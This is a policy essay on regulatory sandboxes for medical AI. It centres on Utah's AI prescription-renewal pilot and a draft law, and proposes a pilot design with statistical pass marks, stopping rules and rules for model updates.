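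Nobody seems to have settled how good the AI has to be. The agreement lists benchmarks for moving between phases, such as physicians' agreement with the AI, but gives no pass marks. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. By early November, ten months after the agreement began, Doctronic was still in its first phase.

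### Utah's draft law

Utah's sandbox may already be affecting its laws. A draft law on clinical AI, which the state's AI office published on 24 November 2026 for the next legislative session, is a more likely example than the mental health chatbot law the legislature passed in March 2025. The office was less than a year old when that law passed, and its agreement on the teenagers' app can't have produced much evidence by then. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out the draft law's main terms.

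The draft distinguishes AI that assists a clinician from AI that acts before a clinician has meaningfully reviewed its output. Meaningful review means that a licensed provider looks at the output for each patient before it takes effect and can reject it. Checking afterwards or checking only a sample doesn't count. AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a mitigation agreement.

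Doctronic's first phase would meet this test of meaningful review, but its second and third phases would not, and neither would the later stages of the acne pilot. If the draft became law and both pilots succeeded, the companies would still need a temporary agreement to continue, and legislators would have to change the law again to give them a permanent route. That may be the right level of caution for now, but the draft sets the rules for unreviewed AI before Doctronic has tried working without review, so evidence from its later phases can't have informed those rules.

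Other parts of the draft address problems that critics of the pilot had raised. Michelle Mello of Stanford argued in JAMA Health Forum that Doctronic's contract was unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injured patients. Under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability, and whoever controls an AI that acts before review could be sued like a health care provider. As in California, complaints may have shaped the proposed rule more than the company's monthly figures. Nonalgorithmic mentions no pilot result among the reasons for the draft.

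The timing makes it hard for Utah's legislature to use the results. Doctronic's 12 months end in early January 2027 unless the state extends them, and its final report would then be due in early February. The legislature meets for 45 days from January, so the session could be half over when the report arrives.

The legislature also can't settle everything, because federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's monthly reports go to the state, but if other states copy Utah, the FDA may eventually have to write a national rule, and it will need those reports just as NHTSA needed California's.

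### Proposals in Washington and London

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations (Hooper Lundy), renewable four times for a maximum of ten years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the program and could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. Companies would have to report harm to people's health, safety or finances within 72 hours. The office would tell Congress which rules it had waived and which Congress should consider changing.

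The bill therefore names someone who must act, which most vehicle trials did not do. But a list of waived rules is a poor basis for repealing them, because a rule may be waived often either because it is useless or because many companies want to escape it. Congress would need to know what happened to the public while the rule was waived. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has opposed the bill for putting companies' interests ahead of public safety. Ten years is also long enough for a temporary waiver to become normal practice, and renewing one would be easier than writing a permanent rule, as Singapore found.

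The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would get licences to test AI in areas such as health care and housing, with particular regulations suspended or modified for a limited time. The government promised close supervision, said it would stop tests that broke their terms, and ruled out relaxing some protections, including workers' rights. If a test went well, ministers could make the change permanent faster than through an ordinary act of parliament.

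This would fix the usual problem of good results that nobody acts on. But a minister who launched a test and wants growth has good reason to call it a success, and a faster procedure gives parliament less time to question the evidence. A British test would be more convincing if the licence stated beforehand what result would count as failure.

### How AI trials differ from vehicle trials

**The product changes more easily.** Robotaxi companies update their software too, but a robotaxi keeps doing the same job. After physicians judged 31% of the Doctronic system's escalations overly cautious, co-CEO Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare patients a wait, but the first-phase results would then describe a more cautious AI than the one that later works without prior approval. Mello warns that a vendor can change a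 tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Unlike Zoox's exemption, Doctronic's agreement doesn't list the software version among the contents of its monthly reports. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run.

**AI sandboxes often have no unit of exposure equivalent to the mile.** Suppose an AI wrongly renews 20 prescriptions in every 1,000. If each lasts 30 days, patients spend a total of 20 months on drugs they shouldn't be taking. If each lasts 90 days, the total is 60 months, even though the error rate per request is the same. The choice of unit matters even more for a chatbot. If one message in 10,000 gets a harmful reply, nearly one in four people who send 50 messages a week (2,600 a year) will get at least one harmful reply within the year.

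Harm from AI is harder to see than a car crash, which happens at a known time and place, usually in front of witnesses. If an AI renews a blood pressure drug that no longer suits a patient, the patient may fall ill weeks later and see a doctor who doesn't know an AI was involved. Doctronic has to report only the outcomes it becomes aware of. A job applicant rejected by hiring software can't tell whether the program was unfair, and the unfairness may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions across groups of people.

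Most AI trials will also have few bystanders like the people who reported stalled robotaxis in San Francisco. The nearest equivalent in the Doctronic pilot is the pharmacist, who can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. In the second phase, Doctronic is due to start tracking how often pharmacists do this.

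## Designing an AI pilot whose results can support a rule

Regulators of self-driving vehicles usually started with a permit and a reporting form, and worked out later what they could learn from the reports. A better approach is to start with the rule that the trial might change. For example, a hypothetical state might be deciding whether to let an AI renew prescriptions for common long-term drugs without a physician's prior approval. Its pilot would resemble Doctronic's in Utah, but with a pass mark and a decision tied to each possible result.

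### The question and the pass mark

Before the first patient joins, the state publishes the question the pilot is meant to answer. Should the law let an AI renew the drugs on a given list without prior approval, if it makes a serious error with fewer than one patient in 1,000 and gets people their medicine sooner? California collected disengagement reports for eleven years without a question like this. The Dutch transport ministry has written down what it wants to learn from its new pilots, but its questions are too open-ended to have a pass mark.

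CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, also recommends setting measurable success criteria when planning a sandbox. *MARLA* (2026), a paper proposing a learning cycle for the EU's AI Act, notes that the act makes "evidence-based regulatory learning" an objective of sandboxes.

The limit of one in 1,000 is an assumption for this example. A state should base its limit on how often physicians make comparable errors, a rate it would probably have to measure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that clinicians covering for a colleague often work through refill requests in a queue, with little individual review. It also says that precise national data on the depth of this review are limited.

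### What to count

In this pilot, a serious error occurs when the AI recommends renewal but a physician refuses it because of a problem that an independent panel thinks could have put the patient in hospital or worse. The physician decides before seeing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the error rate could fall just because physicians had come to trust the AI. The panel also reads a random sample of cases where the physician and the AI agreed, since both may have missed something.

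The reviewing physician needs the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that a pharmacy's dispensing record doesn't reliably show recent kidney tests or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A reviewer with only the AI's inputs would miss the errors this gap causes.

Errors alone would be a bad measure, because an AI that refused every request would make none. The state therefore also counts unnecessary referrals to a physician and the days patients go without their medicine. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Detecting this requires checking each patient's treatment after six and twelve months.

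Every count needs a matching measure of use, or the state will have the same problem as NHTSA, which has crash reports without mileage. The company reports the number of patients, requests, renewals and days of medicine supplied, broken down by drug and software version. The error rate is per patient because several renewals for one person aren't independent tests.

Pooling results for different drugs can hide a danger. Suppose 150 of the first 3,000 patients take anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding. If the AI makes no serious errors, its serious error rate across all drugs is probably below 0.1%, but its rate for anticoagulants could still be as high as 2%. The final rule should keep prior approval for any risky group of drugs with too few patients to assess separately.

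### Stages and stopping rules

The pilot has four stages. The last column applies the same 3/m formula used for crash-free miles and assumes the AI has made no serious errors so far.

| Stage | Total patients by the end | What the AI may do | Serious-error rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Recommend renewals of low-risk drugs, with a physician deciding every case | Above 3% |
| 2 | 500 | Recommend renewals of any drug on the list, with a physician deciding every case | Above 0.6% |
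| 3 | 3,000 | The same, at any clinic that joins | Above 0.1% |
| 4 | 6,000 | Renew without prior approval for a randomly chosen half of the new patients | Above 0.05% |

The totals include only patients for whom the AI recommended a renewal. If the AI passes 28% of requests to clinicians, as Doctronic's did, the first three stages will take about 4,200 requests.

In this pilot, physicians decide every case for much longer than in Utah, where Doctronic may switch to review after the fact once it has had 250 patients. Even if those 250 cases included no serious errors, there could still be 12 among the next 1,000 patients. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the 1,500 people in stage 4 whose renewals no physician approves beforehand should face at most one or two serious errors on average. A physician reviews each of these renewals within one working day, without knowing whether it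 has already gone to the pharmacy.

Only Stage 4 tests the benefit, by comparing two randomly assigned groups to see whether skipping the physician gets people their medicine sooner. Utah's office acknowledges that its pilot has an unknown self-selection bias because the patients are volunteers. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it can't show that people who didn't volunteer would fare as well.

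The stopping rules are simple enough to publish in advance:

- **One serious error** pauses AI renewals of that drug until the analyst has found the cause.
- **Two serious errors** in the first three stages end the count, and the company has to start again with a new version.
- **A death or hospital admission** that the AI may have caused stops all renewals without prior approval while the panel investigates.
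- **Two serious errors in stage 4** bring back prior approval for every patient.

If the AI makes exactly one serious error in the first three stages, stage 3 continues to 4,740 patients, the number needed to rule out the same rate after one error. This extension helps companies with good AIs. An AI that makes one serious error per 10,000 patients has only a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 without any, but the extension raises its chance of passing to 93%. An AI exactly at the limit of one in 1,000 would pass 8% of the time instead of 5%. The plan allows only one extension because a second would give bad AIs another chance to pass.

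The state also publishes what it will do with each result:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The AI passes stage 3, and patients in stage 4 get their medicine sooner without more harm | Propose a permanent rule for the drugs with enough cases |
| The AI passes stage 3, but patients get no clear benefit | Let the waiver end and keep the requirement for prior approval |
| The AI makes two serious errors in the first three stages | Keep the current law and publish the causes |
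| One group of drugs causes problems or has too few patients | Leave that group out of the permanent rule |
| The deadline arrives before stage 4 is complete | Publish the results so far, then close the pilot or extend it once with a new deadline |

The last result is quite likely. After ten months, Doctronic was still in its first phase. If that phase still covers 250 patients, the company was getting fewer than 25 a month, and 3,000 would take more than ten years. One remedy, similar to Tesla's shadow mode, is to have patients who ask an ordinary clinic for a renewal also answer the AI's questions, while the clinic handles the request as usual. A group of clinics with 1,000 such requests a month could supply 3,000 cases in a little over four months. Their physicians' decisions would also provide the human error rate the state needs to set its pass mark.

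### When the company updates the model

In its proposal, part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises to continuously improve its AI, including by feeding clinical outcomes back into its training. The AI at the end of a pilot may therefore be quite different from the one at the start.

Suppose the company in the example updates its model after 1,800 patients without a serious error, and the new version handles another 1,200 without one. Together they make 3,000, but the new version's own record rules out only a rate above 0.25%, or one in 400. The state needs to decide in advance how much of the old record still counts:

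- **The count continues** if the update can only turn renewals into referrals. A new rule that sends every patient with kidney disease to a physician can't add a wrong renewal.
- **The count restarts** if the update could produce renewals that the old version would have refused. Adjusting the AI to refer fewer patients, as Doctronic's co-CEO has suggested, falls into this group.
- **Cosmetic changes** need only a log entry and a check that the AI's decisions stay the same.

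The first rule matters for safety because a company might put off an urgent fix to protect its record if every update restarted the count. Most urgent fixes make an AI more cautious, so the company could install them at once. The third rule avoids the trouble that German shuttle operators had with comfort updates.

Before a larger update goes live, the analyst runs the stored cases through the new version and sends any changed decisions to the panel. If the panel finds no serious errors, a company in stage 1, 2 or 3 can stay there while it builds up a new count. A company in stage 4 goes back to prior approval. Old cases can't entirely replace new patients, because the new version might ask questions the old one never did, and nobody knows how the earlier patients would have answered them.

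A permanent rule would face the same problem every time a company released a new model. It should therefore specify the test that each version must pass, rather than approve one version indefinitely.

### Who reports and who checks

Reporting requirements grow with the pilot. In the first two stages, the company files a short monthly count and the full record of each disagreement between the AI and a physician. Stage 3 adds figures for each clinic, and stage 4 adds hospital visits. The CPUC similarly tied reporting to scale, with a threshold of 300 trips a quarter. It also accepted copies of companies' federal crash reports, which avoided some duplicate paperwork.

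The company can't be the only source of information. Pharmacists, patients and their regular doctors may notice problems the company misses, as did the San Franciscans who reported stalled robotaxis. The example state would have pharmacists send it a copy of any case they refer to the company's physicians. It then wouldn't have to rely on the company to pass on complaints, unlike California's DMV, which relies on companies to pass on police notices.

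Doctors and pharmacists outside the company have already influenced Utah's pilot. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the drug list, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and having the AI ask about bleeding before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots. The critics raised these risks without waiting for a patient to be injured.

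The company has 24 hours after learning of a serious error or possible injury to report it and hand over the complete record, including the conversation, the software version and the pharmacy data. The Cruise case showed that a summary isn't enough. The analyst also compares a random sample of the company's ordinary reports with the original records.

The analyst could be a university team that the state pays from a fee on all participants, so that no company chooses or pays its own analyst. Utah has moved in this direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can vet outside auditors under the office's agreement with Nolla.

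The state also needs penalties for moderate problems. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, Utah's office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The example state could instead remove a drug, limit the number of new patients or bring back prior approval, much as California's DMV can now restrict a fleet's area or hours. A company that leaves early still has to hand over its data, because otherwise the companies with the worst results could withhold the evidence by leaving.

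Every quarter, the state publishes the number of patients, referrals and errors for each group of drugs and each software version. Patients' identities and the design of the AI stay secret. The state decides what to publish before the pilot starts, so that the public doesn't have to wait for that decision as it has at the CPUC.

A common format would make the results more useful. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), which presents open-source software for testing AI in the EU's sandboxes, argues that the evidence must be comparable, traceable and reusable across organisations and countries. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues for sharing exit reports, so that one company's interpretation of the law can help others.

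### A date for the decision

The analyst's report is due 24 months after the first patient joins or once stage 4 is complete, whichever comes first. The regulator then has 90 days to propose a new rule, keep the existing one, or publicly explain what evidence is missing and when that evidence will be available. The state should choose the start date so that the report arrives before the legislature meets, which Doctronic's report may not do.

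The plan also has to cover what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. A reasonable compromise between letting the waiver continue and ending it overnight is to bring back prior approval for everyone and admit no new patients until the regulator decides. If the waiver continued, the company would have little reason to want a decision, and an abrupt end would make patients suffer for the regulator's delay.

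Several proposals try to connect sandboxes to permanent rules. National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) proposes making reform of the rules themselves the purpose of Senator Cruz's bill, and limiting the scope and duration of waivers so that they don't become a privilege. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's sandboxes have no external channel to the bodies that write technical standards, and recommends that the rules for running sandboxes make feedback to those bodies an explicit aim. The prescribing pilot would need a similar channel to the FDA. OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) makes closing a sandbox and learning from it one of three main steps, along with planning and running it.

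Regulators can make some decisions automatic. Under Bennear and Wiener's decision framework, this depends on whether they have enough data to set thresholds now. The example state has enough data to set thresholds for moving between stages, so those moves need no new political decision. It doesn't have enough to write the permanent rule in advance, because officials still have to weigh the errors against the benefits.

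### How well the record supports each element

| Element | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A count of use | Strong | Waymo's mileage allowed comparisons with human drivers, which federal crash reports alone could not |
| Evidence from third parties | Strong | San Francisco's complaints led to stoppage reports and a state law |
| Prompt, complete incident reports | Fairly strong | Cruise's omission delayed the DMV, while Zoox's report on smoke led to a recall within three weeks |
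| Measures tied to harm | Strong on the problem, weak on the solution | Disengagement counts failed, but their replacements are only months old |
| Publication with narrow secrecy | Moderate | Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against public files, but no rule clearly came from such a check |
| An independent analyst | Moderate, from other fields | All five programs that McCray and colleagues identified had one body assess the evidence and another decide |
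| Reporting that grows with scale | Weak | The CPUC has tried it, but its effect on small companies is unclear |
| Penalties short of closure | Weak | California's DMV has had formal powers of this kind only since April 2026 |
| A deadline for a decision | Weak | Dates alone achieved little in Germany and Singapore, though five-year reviews worked for American air standards |
| A question and pass mark set in advance | Inference | Vehicle regulators rarely set one, so the record mainly shows the cost of going without |

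The stage sizes are calculated, and the calculation is reliable as long as patients are statistically independent and the AI stays the same. The rules for model updates are inferences, so a state should expect to revise them after its first pilot.

### Objections

**Small companies may not be able to afford this pilot.** Nolla's acne service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce, which wouldn't pay for much of a physician's time. At five minutes each, 4,200 requests would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. Using requests that clinics already handle would remove most of this cost. A company that still couldn't reach 3,000 patients could sell its AI as an assistant to physicians, who would still approve every renewal. Lowering the pass mark for small companies would be a mistake, because patients face the same risk whatever the company's size.

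**Companies may not join.** NHTSA dropped AV STEP partly for this reason. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. A voluntary pilot works best when companies can't legally offer the product without it, which is generally true of AI prescribing. Where the product is already legal, as with most chatbots, the state would need a law requiring every company that offers it to report. A pilot should also be selective. The German appliedAI Institute recommends clear criteria that favour highly novel systems, so that sandboxes produce significant insights.

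**Companies will game any fixed measure**, but they find it harder to improve two opposing measures at once. An AI that refers more patients to physicians makes fewer errors but more unnecessary referrals. Companies might also recruit healthy patients on simple drugs, so the state reports results by age and drug and lets clinics enrol everyone who qualifies and agrees. The analyst reviews the measures every six months. When one changes, the company reports both the old and new versions for three months. California's DMV didn't require such an overlap when it abolished disengagement reports.

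**Regulators don't have the staff.** *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists regulators' capacity as one of three main challenges for the EU's sandboxes. The best answer is to collect less data and read all of it. If physicians disagreed with 9% of the AI's renewals, as in Utah, the panel would see about 270 disagreements in the first three stages. Reviewing those and 300 randomly chosen agreements, at 20 minutes per case, would take one reviewer about 190 hours. A state that can't pay for this shouldn't run the pilot, because nobody would be checking the company's results.

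**A pilot may delay a rule that is already justified.** California could have known without years of robotaxi trials that companies should answer calls from firefighters. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Utah could have objected to that clause without patient data, but its office proposed deleting it in May 2026, when the pilot was already running. A state should therefore list the rules that don't depend on the results, such as liability for injuries and a ban on controlled substances, and put them in force before the first patient joins.

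Sometimes the state shouldn't run a pilot. The OECD advises that sandboxes offer less benefit where risks are low or the rules are already well established, and CIPL recommends checking whether another tool would work better. If testing on past medical records showed that an AI regularly misses dangerous drug combinations, the state could refuse the waiver without exposing any patients to the risk.
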